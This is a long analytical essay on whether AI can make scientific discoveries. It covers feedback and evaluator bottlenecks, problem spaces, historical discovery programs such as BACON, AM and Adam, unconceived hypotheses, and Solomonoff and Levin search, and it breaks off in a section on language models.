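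Researchers are trying to make the slow evaluators faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes new "virtual cell" models, which aim to predict, without a laboratory experiment, how cells respond to drugs. Other researchers are automating the experiments. Sina's Chinese news report *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) describes a $20 million project at Northwestern University in which AI designs proteins and automated equipment makes and tests them. The project plans to make and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are still mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder.

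### What Hassabis and Kohli look for in a problem

Hassabis's Nobel lecture lists three features of a problem that suits AI. It should have:

- a massive combinatorial search space;
- a clear objective function, meaning a score to improve;
- either a lot of data or an accurate and efficient simulator.

Kohli names nearly the same "ingredients". In an interview with Sequoia Capital, he reduced them to one test, whether you can find a trustworthy evaluator. For a program like AlphaEvolve, the evaluator must also be fast. People can score candidates, but only as many as they have time to judge accurately.

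Both researchers count a vast space as a point in a problem's favour. This does not really conflict with the argument against automation, in which a vast space is an obstacle. A small space does not need AI, because an ordinary program can go through it item by item. In a large space, the score and the data make the search feasible.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, meets all three criteria. The search space is the set of about 10^300 possible shapes. The data were about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades and collected in the Protein Data Bank. The target was an average error below one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, because less accurate predictions were of little use to experimenters.

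The score came from CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its main measure, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and averages the percentages of the chain that lie within one, two, four and eight ångströms of their measured positions. A half-right prediction therefore scores higher than an entirely wrong one, as with the display on the lock. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached atomic accuracy, and the organisers declared the problem solved.

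People had paid for this feedback long before DeepMind used it. According to Kohli, measuring one structure could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even at $100,000 each, 170,000 structures would come to $17 billion. People also supplied much of the bias, as AlphaFold 2's designers built knowledge of evolution and physics into the network. They had reason to think there was an answer to find, because Christian Anfinsen had argued in a 1972 Nobel lecture that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest energy.

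Checking a protein's structure can be far easier than finding it. Kohli tells of a biologist who had collected laboratory data on one protein for ten years without working out its structure. AlphaFold 2 produced a structure that fitted the data perfectly. The biologist then asked, "What do I do next?" AlphaFold could not help with that, because it only predicts shapes.

The criteria describe problems on which DeepMind had already succeeded, and they were stated by people who led that work. They are good evidence that a problem with these features is tractable, but weaker evidence about problems that lack them, because DeepMind mostly chose not to attempt those. Choosing a research question would not meet the criterion of having a clear score, unless someone finds a way to measure what a question is worth.

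### Results that nobody can reach faster

Even a searcher with a good bias and a reliable score might fail to solve some problems. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who has spent four decades studying simple programs, answers the title's question with a firm no. His argument is about how long it takes to find out what a system will do, even when its rules are known.

An astronomer who knows a planet's orbit can calculate where the planet will be in ten years without working through every day in between, but Wolfram holds that many systems have no such shortcut. In his view, every physical process is a computation, and so is every attempt to predict one. Under his "principle of computational equivalence", these computations are at most equal in sophistication. A predictor therefore has no general way to reach the result before the system does, and some outcomes can be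 found only by running every step. Wolfram calls this *computational irreducibility*.

The standard examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, a fixed rule turns a row of black and white cells into a new row below it, then another, and so on. Each new cell depends only on the three nearest cells in the row above, so there are just 256 possible rules. When Wolfram ran them all in 1981, some, such as rule 30, produced patterns far more complicated than the rules seemed to allow.

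Wolfram also tried to get a neural network to find shortcuts. It had about 800,000 parameters and trained on 32 million examples of one automaton's behaviour. Wolfram then asked it to predict the rest of a pattern from its beginning. It was usually right where the pattern was simple, but only vaguely right where it was complicated. Longer training helped, but by less and less. The network was tiny by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence of what a larger one could do. Wolfram accepts that a model that can write and run code could simply run the rule, but that would not be a shortcut.

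The principle of computational equivalence is a conjecture. Mathematicians have proved a weaker result, the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that some problems can be solved with a certain amount of computation but not with much less. Nobody has shown how many of the questions scientists care about are like this.

Wolfram says the limit applies to humans as well as to any AI we build. In his account, science is possible because irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of reducibility, where a shortcut exists, and scientists mostly work in those. He thinks AI can help find more of them. So if Wolfram is right, nobody will ever finish science, but his argument gives no reason to think that machines will do less of it than people. When the only way to get an answer is to run every step, a computer has the advantage over a person working by hand.

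Hassabis's lecture contains the conjecture that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. Despite appearances, this can be compatible with the previous point, because a computation can be efficient without skipping any steps. Running a thousand steps of rule 30, for example, takes about a million cell updates, which computer scientists would call efficient. The two claims conflict only if some natural processes, perhaps including certain quantum systems, take too much computation to simulate at all. For those processes, the only evaluator would be the experiment itself.

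### More ideas than laboratories can test

If feedback is the scarce resource, AI that makes ideas easier to produce should leave scientists with more ideas than they can test. There is now some evidence of this from Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026). In *AI in Science*, they combined about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The study is a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and the FutureTech research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

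Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and they reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

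These are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall points out that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Usage records give some support to the estimates about checking. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, found that the scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests.

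A backlog of hypotheses can grow because weak ideas come faster than anyone can reject them, so its growth does not mean that it contains discoveries. Codreanu told Annelies Gamble (2026), in an interview in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not looked at the quality of the hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering.

Nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments and data collection as their main constraint, and in the physical sciences and engineering it was closer to a third. In many fields, according to Sina, researchers spend almost eight hours a week on this work. If experiments take up eight hours of a scientist's 40-hour week and AI does everything else instantly, projects could go at most five times faster. The limit would be higher if AI also chose better experiments, so that each project needed fewer. Codreanu expects AI to help in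 this way, for instance by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. Gamble points out that the hard part is deciding what to aim for, since a hypothesis that is easy to test may add little to what is known.

The availability of feedback also seems to affect which questions scientists take on. Most of the scientists surveyed said AI had broadened the research agenda in their field. Yet nearly half said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, and Sina reports that fewer than 30% had become more willing to try risky ones. The safer projects had plenty of data and clear standards for judging the result, similar to the features Hassabis and Kohli look for.

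## What must be specified before a machine can search for discoveries

Projects with plenty of data and clear standards are also the easiest to describe to a machine. The argument's second premise is that a machine needs such a description before it can search. How restrictive this requirement is depends on what the description must contain.

### The four parts of a search

In the 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote one of the first programs that could prove theorems in logic. Newell and Simon went on to describe problem solving, by people as well as computers, as a search through a *problem space*. Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving*, explain the idea with a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5:

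DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

A program that searches for the answer needs:

- a language for writing candidates, in this case lists that pair letters with digits;
- operations that generate candidates, such as changing the digit paired with a letter;
- an evaluator, which here adds the first two numbers and compares the result with the third;
- a stopping rule, which here is to stop when the sum is correct.

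A problem space can be defined by a rule that generates the candidates, without listing them. The language and operations can produce all 9! = 362,880 ways to pair the nine remaining letters with the nine remaining digits. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, calls a problem space a "generative representation" of the possible solutions. The rule can be short even if the space is enormous. For example, "all strings of up to 50 tokens" covers most research questions.

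A rule like that makes a search possible but not efficient. Someone who tried five assignments a minute would need about a month for the puzzle, yet many people solve it in ten minutes. They start with the right-hand column, where 5 + 5 makes T zero and carries a one, and then repeatedly choose the column with the fewest unknowns. This settles six more letters without guessing and leaves six ways to assign the last three digits.

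The choice of space can matter even more. Simon and Newell imagine a tennis club that wants to arrange a knockout tournament for 109 players with as few matches as possible. Searching through all the possible draws would be hopeless, but it is also unnecessary, because every match eliminates one player and so any draw takes exactly 108 matches.

Simon and Newell admitted that they had only fragmentary ideas about how people come up with a good space to search. Four decades later, Ohlsson still listed this as an open problem, along with where people's goals come from. In one of his examples, which resembles Kepler's situation, an astronomer might try either to reconcile the observations with circular orbits or to find the true shape of the orbits. The ellipse is a possible answer only to the second problem.

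Some critics concluded that the real problem solving is over once someone has chosen the space to search. Simon and Newell replied that people would then find every chess problem after their first trivial, since they could reuse the same space, yet people still find some of these problems hard.

### A question as a set of answers

Asking a question can itself define a space. The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed in 1973 that "questions set up a choice-situation between a set of propositions", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The propositions are the ones that count as answers. "Is there life on Mars?" corresponds to a set of two, that there is and that there isn't. For an enzyme E, a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, one can write:

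"Which yeast gene encodes E?" = { "gene g encodes E" : g is a yeast gene }

Asking which yeast gene encodes a particular enzyme already defines the hypothesis space, because yeast has about 6,000 genes and each is a possible answer. If several genes might each encode the enzyme, the complete answer could be any combination of genes, and there are 2^6,000, or about 10^1,806, combinations. A laboratory can still search them with 6,000 yes-or-no questions, one per gene.

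"Why do organisms age?" looks similar at first:

"Why do organisms age?" = { "organisms age because p" : p is … }

To list the possible answers to "Why do organisms age?" in the form "organisms age because p", we need a rule for what p can be. If p can be any proposition, the list includes "organisms age because Paris is in France". If p has to be something that would explain ageing, we need a standard for explanations, and biologists use more than one. Some want to know why natural selection has not removed ageing, and others want to know what goes wrong in old cells. The list also depends on the concepts available. A biologist in 1900 could not have included the shortening of telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, because nobody had described telomeres yet.

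Hamblin held that knowing what counts as an answer amounts to knowing the question. This fits the yeast question much better than the one about ageing. Edwards's *Why?* (1967) gives a counterexample. Someone might ask what the meaning of life is without being able to say what kind of answer would be relevant, then fall in love and feel that they had found the answer. Many good research questions are probably a little like this at first, in that the person asking can't fully say what would count as an answer.

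Hamblin's definition also affects how many questions are possible. If every set of propositions is a question, 20 propositions give 2^20, or more than a million, questions. An infinite language has more sets of sentences than sentences, so there would be more questions than texts. This seems to support the premise that the research space is larger than the space of language, but nearly all of these sets are impossible to describe in writing at any length, so human researchers could not ask those questions either.

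### Problems that become defined along the way

Scientists study ageing without a complete list of possible answers. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) considered how anyone makes progress on such problems. Roughly, a *well structured* problem has a definite test for solutions that a machine can apply, and a space that can represent every state and all the knowledge the solver might need. An *ill structured* problem lacks some of this.

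Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The architect starts without a definite test for a good house. A list of everything to consider would have to include geodesic domes, camel hides and ice, and it would always be incomplete. But the architect doesn't need the list, because the task brings to mind a few things to settle early, such as the site and the number of storeys. Thinking about the heating then brings up fuels, and perhaps the coldest temperature to plan for. At any moment the architect is working on a small problem that is fairly well structured, although the whole project isn't.

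Simon sketched a program that would work this way. One part would solve the current small problem. Another would detect familiar features, fetch related information from a large memory, and change the problem by adding goals, limits or options. Information from the outside world could also change the problem, as when a robot's action has an unexpected result. Simon concluded that AI needed no fundamentally new mechanisms for ill structured problems.

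The same account applies to some work that looks completely formal. Proof checking is mechanical, but a mathematician who is stuck may borrow an idea from another proof or represent the problem differently. Simon pointed out that finding proofs becomes an ill-structured problem if people must define all such resources in advance. He thought ingenuity generally involves going beyond the original space.

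Biologists study ageing by replacing the big question with smaller ones, such as which single-gene changes make nematode worms live longer. A laboratory can test the worm's roughly 20,000 genes one by one. But there is no rule for combining the results into an answer to the original question, and biologists might have reached a different theory if they had chosen different smaller questions.

Simon's sketch therefore weakens the second premise but doesn't remove it. The problem need not be completely defined at the start, but the architect drew options from an already well-stocked memory, and Simon warned that a solver tends to fit new information into its existing categories.

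### Searching for hypotheses and experiments together

Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, watched people extend a hypothesis space in the laboratory. The study used BigTrak, a toy tank that people program by pressing keys for moving, turning and firing. Twenty students learned to use all the keys except one, marked RPT. The researchers told them that RPT meant "repeat" and took a number, and asked them to find out how it worked.

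RPT 3 makes the tank repeat its last three instructions once. Seventeen of the 20 students initially assumed that the number set how many times to repeat something. None started with the idea that it selects which instructions to repeat, but 19 worked out the rule, after an average of about 20 minutes and 18 programs.

The students found the rule in two ways. Thirteen eventually ran programs without a hypothesis, just to see what would happen, until they worked out the rule from one result. The other seven saw that no fixed unit of repetition could fit their results and thought of a new role for the number. In a second study, five of ten students proposed the correct rule before running any programs, because the researchers kept asking them for more ideas.

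Dunbar and Klahr describe discovery as a search in a space of hypotheses and a space of experiments, each of which guides the other. A hypothesis suggests which experiment to run, and an experiment can suggest a hypothesis that the searcher had not considered. A searcher can therefore find the correct hypothesis even if the initial hypothesis space did not include it.

Experiments do not have this effect on everybody. Twenty-two children aged 8 to 11 took the same test, and only two found the rule. The children ran the most informative kind of program as often as the students did (17% of the time), but most had no hypothesis that could explain the results. They kept treating the number as a count. Some decided that the tank repeated things half that many times, or that the number had no effect.

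BigTrak was a very small world with one rule, which the researchers knew, and the tank showed the result of each program immediately.

Schunn and Klahr (1995) used a more complicated task in *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* and found that two spaces were not enough. More than 100 students tried to work out how a mystery command rearranged a milk truck's delivery round. At first the students described the results as single steps moving about. Later they described whole segments of the round being put in order, and some started counting how often the driver jumped up and down at the end. The students also invented new kinds of experiment. Schunn and Klahr therefore added a space of ways to represent the data and a space of experimental methods. They noted that there was no known universal language for describing such representations, or any known way to generate them all.

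### BACON

The discovery programs of the following decades show how much of this work people did before the machine started. BACON is the simplest case. To find Kepler's third law, it needed two variables with their values, the operations of multiplying and dividing, and a few rules:

- if a quantity is constant, report it as a law;
- if two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio;
- if one rises as the other falls, calculate their product.

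The table shows these rules applied to modern figures. D is a planet's average distance from the sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and P is the number of years it takes to orbit the sun.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
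| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program calculates D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the ratio by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two terms to get D³/P², which is constant to within 0.2%. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's third law.

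The program finds the formula itself, since nobody put it in. But if each exponent is a whole number from −3 to 3, there are only 7 × 7 = 49 formulas of this type, and a program could quickly check them all without any clever rules. People also chose distance and period as the variables and decided how nearly constant a quantity had to be. This threshold served as both the evaluator and the stopping rule. Schunn and Klahr class BACON as a model of how scientists form and judge hypotheses, not of how they choose experiments.

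### AM and the help it had from Lisp

Douglas Lenat's AM, a program from the 1970s, explored elementary mathematics with no particular problem to solve. It defined new concepts, collected examples of them and made conjectures that connected them (Lenat, 1979, *AM article for AI Handbook*). Lenat supplied about a hundred starting concepts, which included sets and lists but not numbers, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics suggested what to do next, and others rated how interesting the results were.

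AM arrived at numbers through lists of the same length, and then at multiplication and divisors. One of its heuristics was to look at extreme cases. Applying this to divisors, AM picked out numbers with very few of them, including the primes, which have exactly two. It then conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. AM also found a use for Goldbach's conjecture in constructing angles. Given angles of prime size (plus 0° and 1°), one can get within a degree of any angle up to 180° by adding two of them.

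Mathematicians already knew AM's important results. Most of its other concepts were either familiar or worthless, such as an operation that checks whether two things are equal and puts the answer, true or false, into a set.

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) re-examined why AM had succeeded. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language built around lists, and made new concepts partly by changing those programs slightly. In Lisp, one can define two lists as equal if their first items are equal and the remainders of the lists are equal. A small, blind change that drops the condition about the first items makes the definition accept any two lists of the same length. This change led AM to the idea of number, one of the most important concepts in mathematics.

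Such luck was common because Lisp and elementary mathematics have a similar structure, so a short piece of Lisp often still has a mathematical meaning after it is altered. Writing candidates in Lisp therefore acted much like an inductive bias, although Lenat had not chosen the language for that reason. Lisp became less helpful as AM moved into new areas, where it needed new heuristics. These were much longer pieces of Lisp, and small changes usually made them meaningless.

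Lenat responded by designing a new language in which small changes to a heuristic would again make sense. He used it in Eurisko, AM's successor. Lenat (1983) reports that the program worked in eight areas, including naval fleet design, and discovered some powerful new heuristics. Eurisko may have been able to reconfigure its own search space, as Zenil and colleagues say, but it did so in a language that a person had redesigned for the purpose.

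It is hard to say exactly how much Lisp, the heuristics and its author's choices each contributed to AM's success. The machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich called AM a success because its behaviour was new and interesting, but a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to explain what worked and what didn't.

### Adam

Adam was the first robot scientist that Ross King and colleagues built. It studied yeast's "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believed it had but could not match to a gene. The question was which genes encode these enzymes, and one can list the possible answers. With 13 enzymes and about 6,000 genes, there are about 78,000 statements of the form "gene g encodes enzyme e".

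The team gave Adam a logical model of yeast metabolism that covered about 1,200 genes and 800 substances, along with a database of genes and proteins. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its biologists helped to build the model and designed the basic form of the experiments, including the growth conditions. Adam then worked through the following steps:

1. It used standard bioinformatics software to suggest genes that might encode an orphan enzyme.
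2. From the model, it worked out which nutrients should affect a yeast strain without that gene differently from normal yeast.
3. Its robotic equipment grew both strains with and without those nutrients, and measured their growth for up to five days.
4. It tested statistically whether the growth differed in the way the hypothesis implied.

No human had to think about the individual experiments, though the team advised keeping a technician nearby. Adam tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12 that had no earlier evidence, by the usual standard that such a result had less than a 5% probability of occurring by chance. Twenty tests at that standard would be expected to produce about one false success, but nine of the results had a probability below 1 in 10,000.

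Growth is only indirect evidence of what a gene does, so the researchers purified the proteins from three genes that Adam had proposed for one enzyme and tested them by hand. All three performed the enzyme's function. The researchers also found that the literature already contained strong evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. This evidence was missing from Adam's incomplete database, so it provided a useful check on conclusions Adam had reached independently. In another case, Adam may have made a mistake.

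Adam took more than 6.6 million measurements, or about 330,000 per hypothesis. Its creators called the knowledge it produced modest but not trivial, and thought Adam might have solved a 50-year-old puzzle about the enzyme encoded by three genes.

A machine can make a real discovery in a space that people have fully defined. The space people gave Adam included the statement "Gene g encodes enzyme e" for every gene, but only experiments could show which of these statements were correct. However, Adam could not have decided that orphan enzymes were less interesting than some other feature of yeast.

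### What language models supply

BACON, AM and Adam each needed a new description of their field. A language model can write questions, hypotheses, programs and criteria in ordinary language or code, so nobody has to design a notation before it starts work on yeast or planets. Its fixed vocabulary of tokens still defines a space in advance, but that space includes almost every question a person could write down. Theorists have also described hypothesis spaces that contain every hypothesis a computer could represent. If the second premise requires only that a space be defined in advance, it is true but does little to limit machines.

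Ordinary language, however, is less precise than Adam's logic. "Gene g encodes enzyme e" had exact consequences in the yeast model, whereas "stress speeds up ageing" has none until someone specifies the stress, the organism and what to measure. A language model can suggest these details, and can often write the program that analyses the results. This replaces some of the work the Cambridge biologists did for Adam.

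Language models also supply the operations. They can propose a candidate, combine it with another or revise it after a failed test. They have also absorbed rules of thumb from the writings of many fields, whereas AM stalled because it lacked such rules in new areas. In 1973 Simon wrote that AI programs lacked "a very large long-term memory of potentially evocable information" that could keep changing the problem. A model trained on a large share of what people have written comes close to having such a memory. Simon also thought that no new mechanisms were needed. That is less clear, because people wrote the rules that made up the programs he had in mind, while a language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers.

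Changing a few words in a sentence usually gives another meaningful sentence, much as a small change to AM's Lisp code often gave a meaningful concept. But a meaningful candidate can still be worthless, like AM's operation for putting "true" into a set. Candidates can also be very similar to each other, as most of the AI agents' proposals in the quantum physics laboratory were.

A model can propose an evaluator, but the judgement must eventually rest on something other than the model's own text, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a person who knows what the question was for. Asked about ageing, a model could suggest testing worm genes and counting a gene as important if disabling it makes worms live 20% longer. Someone would still have to keep the worms to find out how long they live. The criterion may also fail to measure ageing, since a change that left the worms barely able to move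 or eat might pass it. The model could propose a second criterion to check the first, but that would need checking too.

There is usually no such experiment for judging questions, as opposed to answers. A model can list criteria for a good research question and score its own questions by them, but the questions that score highly may not turn out to be worth the effort.

This gap also affects the stopping rule. For a puzzle it is enough to stop when the sum is right, but in research it is often unclear whether one has finished. Of the 22 children who studied the tank, 14 said they were absolutely certain how the key worked, and 12 of those were wrong. Knowing when to give up is harder still. Suppose another month of work costs c and has a probability p of producing an answer worth V. Carrying on makes sense only if

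pV − c > 0

and if no other project offers more for the same month. A language model can write this rule down and can estimate c and perhaps p. The value V depends on what the question is worth, and without a way to judge that, a machine can follow a budget but has no good reason to stop sooner or ask for more time.

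## Can ideas nobody has had be included in advance?

Even if a language model's vocabulary covers almost every question a person could write down, a defender of the second premise can reply that discoveries often depend on possibilities nobody has thought of yet, and that nobody can include them in a definition. Biologists, philosophers and economists have each made a version of this argument.

### Uses that nobody can list

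Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, begin with everyday objects. People make screwdrivers to turn screws, but a screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. They call the number of uses "indefinite", meaning that nobody can know them all beforehand, whether or not there are infinitely many. An engine block can serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a wine rack (the cylinders hold the bottles) or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another, since you can't infer that the block will open a coconut from knowing that it holds down paper.

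Their argument against AI then has four steps:

1. A program needs a precise description of the objects it deals with, their properties, and the operations it may perform on them.
2. It can find only what follows from that description.
3. No description implies every use of an object.
4. So there are uses that the program cannot find.

A planning program could work out the coconut trick if someone told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such a corner breaks it, and that coconuts are breakable. But anyone who thought to enter those facts would nearly have found the use already. Roli and colleagues also compare a program's world to a set of LEGO bricks, which fit together in an enormous number of ways, all determined by the bricks' shapes. A child with sticky tape and a cutter can make things that the rules for joining bricks do not cover.

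The third step is plausible for descriptions like the planner's, but a program can start from a more basic description. Holding down paper and cracking coconuts both depend on the block's weight, hardness and shape. A physical simulation with those properties could show the coconut breaking even if nobody had labelled it breakable, and a simulation of plastic would cover LEGO pieces of any shape. Any simulation leaves something out, so it would miss some uses. A program that controlled a robot arm could find some of those by experimenting with real objects.

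Listing uses is also different from generating them. Roli and colleagues described all their examples in ordinary English, so a program that generates English sentences can produce those descriptions too. Psychologists have long tested creativity by asking people for unusual uses of common objects. In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave such a test to 256 people and three chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers got higher average scores for creativity, though the best human answers were as good or better. The chatbots were trained on a great deal of text about ropes and boxes, so this is weak evidence about objects nobody has described. But it shows that a program can suggest uses its makers never entered as facts.

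Roli and colleagues' second argument is that algorithms cannot want anything, so nothing is relevant to them. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) traces this to the way living things make and maintain themselves, which lets them set their own goals. Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's output depends entirely on its input and not on its own history. A post on the forum LessWrong, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, objects that a language model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, are such a history. That answers the point about history but not the one about wanting, though a machine without wants of its own could still look for ways to open a coconut for someone who is hungry.

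The paper concludes that organisms, perhaps even bacteria, can do something no algorithm can. This would require living things to have an ability whose results no computation could reproduce. Unlike a computer, a crow maintains itself, but a computer might still be able to simulate how the crow finds a use for a stick.

### Theories that scientists failed to think of

Scientists often choose a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among the candidates. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that it often was not. Scientists repeatedly accepted a theory because it was the best they knew, when the same evidence also supported another that nobody had yet conceived.

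One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of the body sends out tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the offspring. On this theory, children resemble their parents because the parents' bodies helped to make them. Parent and child could instead be alike because both grew from the same inherited material, which the parent merely passes on. Stanford argues that Darwin never conceived of this possibility, although it fitted the evidence equally well.

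The history of the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, shows that scientists may keep a theory despite contrary evidence when they have no good alternative. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for differences in light's travel time that the Earth's motion through the ether should have caused, and found none. Many physicists kept the ether anyway, according to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*. Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect.

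Critics of Stanford reply that science now has far more people and better methods, so it should miss fewer alternatives. Stanford has since argued that peer review and large, expensive projects make scientists more conservative, which would lead them to miss more. Either way, all of the evidence is about human failures. It shows that a list of hypotheses written today would probably omit important ones, whether a scientist or a program uses it. The history also shows that an idea can be missing from everyone's list and enter science later.

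### What probability to give the unknown

Bayesian theory, which treats learning as revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has a formal version of the problem. The probabilities of all the hypotheses must add up to one. To allow for ideas nobody has had, one can add a "catch-all" hypothesis C, meaning "none of the above". With two known hypotheses, A and B, and some new evidence E, Bayes's rule gives

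P(A | E) = P(E | A)P(A) / [P(E | A)P(A) + P(E | B)P(B) + P(E | C)P(C)]

P(E | C), the probability of the evidence if some unknown theory is true, is hard to assign because "something else" makes no predictions, unlike theories A and B.

Suppose A and B each start with a probability of 0.45 and C with 0.1. The evidence has a probability of 0.02 if A is true and 0.001 if B is true. The verdict on A then depends almost entirely on a number nobody can calculate:

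| Assumed P(E given C) | Resulting probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.02 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 15% |

The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested avoiding the problem by comparing only known hypotheses with each other. In the example, A ends up 20 times as probable as B, whatever one assumes about C. This method ranks the known hypotheses but cannot show whether all of them are wrong. A and B both made the evidence improbable, which is a warning that both may be wrong and a reason to look for another hypothesis.

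In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called "reverse Bayesianism" for revising probabilities when a new possibility turns up. The old possibilities become less probable to make room for the new one, but the ratios between their probabilities stay the same. If A had 0.6 and B had 0.4, and the new possibility gets 0.2, then A falls to 0.48 and B to 0.32, so A is still one and a half times as probable as B. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

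Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that even the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, you see your partner entering your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This possibility, which you had not considered, makes an affair less likely relative to their just being good friends, because the lie now has an innocent explanation. A new hypothesis can therefore change what the old evidence supports, so a machine that adds one to its list may also have to reconsider its earlier conclusions.

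All of these rules take effect after somebody has had the new idea. The party occurred to you because a friend mentioned it.

### A prior that contains every computable hypothesis

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, found a way in the 1960s to include an enormous range of unthought-of hypotheses from the start. Encode the observations as a string of bits, and treat every computer program that prints such strings as a hypothesis about where they came from. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2^−n, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin n times. The probability of seeing a string x is then

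M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. (The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at or below one.) To predict the next bit, compare M for x followed by 0 with M for x followed by 1, and choose the larger.

No catch-all is necessary for theories that a computer can represent, because they are all in the sum. The method also learns remarkably fast. Suppose the true source is a program of K bits. It starts with a weight of 2^−K and never loses it, because it is never wrong. Each time the method predicts the wrong bit, at least half the remaining weight belonged to programs that were also wrong or had stopped printing, and these drop out. After k mistakes, at most 2^−k of the weight is left. This must still include the true program, so

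2^−k ≥ 2^−K, and therefore k ≤ K

If the law behind the observations fits in 1,000 bits, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it runs. As with the learning bound for finite sets of rules, a vast hypothesis space requires surprisingly little data.

However, nobody can compute M exactly. That would require knowing which programs will eventually print x, and some run for ever without printing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell in every case whether another will stop. For example, a short program could go through the even numbers and print a 1 if it found an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. Predicting its output would mean settling the conjecture. Running more programs for longer moves the estimate of M up towards the true value, but there is no general way to know how close it is.

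The weights also depend on the programming language. Translating from one language to another adds a fixed number of bits, which eventually stops mattering as data accumulate. But a 1,000-bit translator can change a program's weight by a factor of 2^1,000, so the choice of language matters a great deal when data are scarce, much as AM's success depended on Lisp. People must also decide what to observe and how to encode it. Solomonoff's programs are possible answers to one question, what comes next in the data, so the prior does not rank research questions.

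Leonid Levin published a search method in 1973 that a computer can actually run. It works when there is a quick way to check a solution, and it runs all programs side by side, giving a program of n bits a share of about 2^−n of the computing time. If a program of n bits finds a solution and checks it in t steps, Levin search succeeds within about

2^n × t steps

A program that runs forever cannot stall the search, because each program gets only its share of the time. For any program that solves the problem, the factor 2^n does not grow with the size of the problem, so the method is close to optimal in theory.

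In practice the factor is so large that the search can find only very short programs. If a computer performs 10^18 steps a second and the solving program needs 1,000 steps, finding a 60-bit program takes about 19 minutes, while finding a 100-bit program, the length of about 12 characters of ordinary text, takes about 40 million years.

So a search method can include an idea from the start and still have no realistic chance of reaching it. There is a related confusion in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), where Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind suggests that an AI looking for the most compact description of the data might have patched Newton's theory of gravity instead of inventing general relativity. Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and an undiscovered planet, "Vulcan", would have been a simpler fix than curved geometry. Complicated intermediate stages can stop a search that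 improves a theory one step at a time and rejects every change that makes it more complicated, but they do not count against the final theory under Solomonoff's prior, which compares finished theories.

### How improbable is a new question?

Language models resemble Solomonoff's prior in one respect. At each step a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, apart from rounding. It therefore gives some probability to every string it has room for, including questions nobody has asked. (Many applications discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, which does exclude some strings.)

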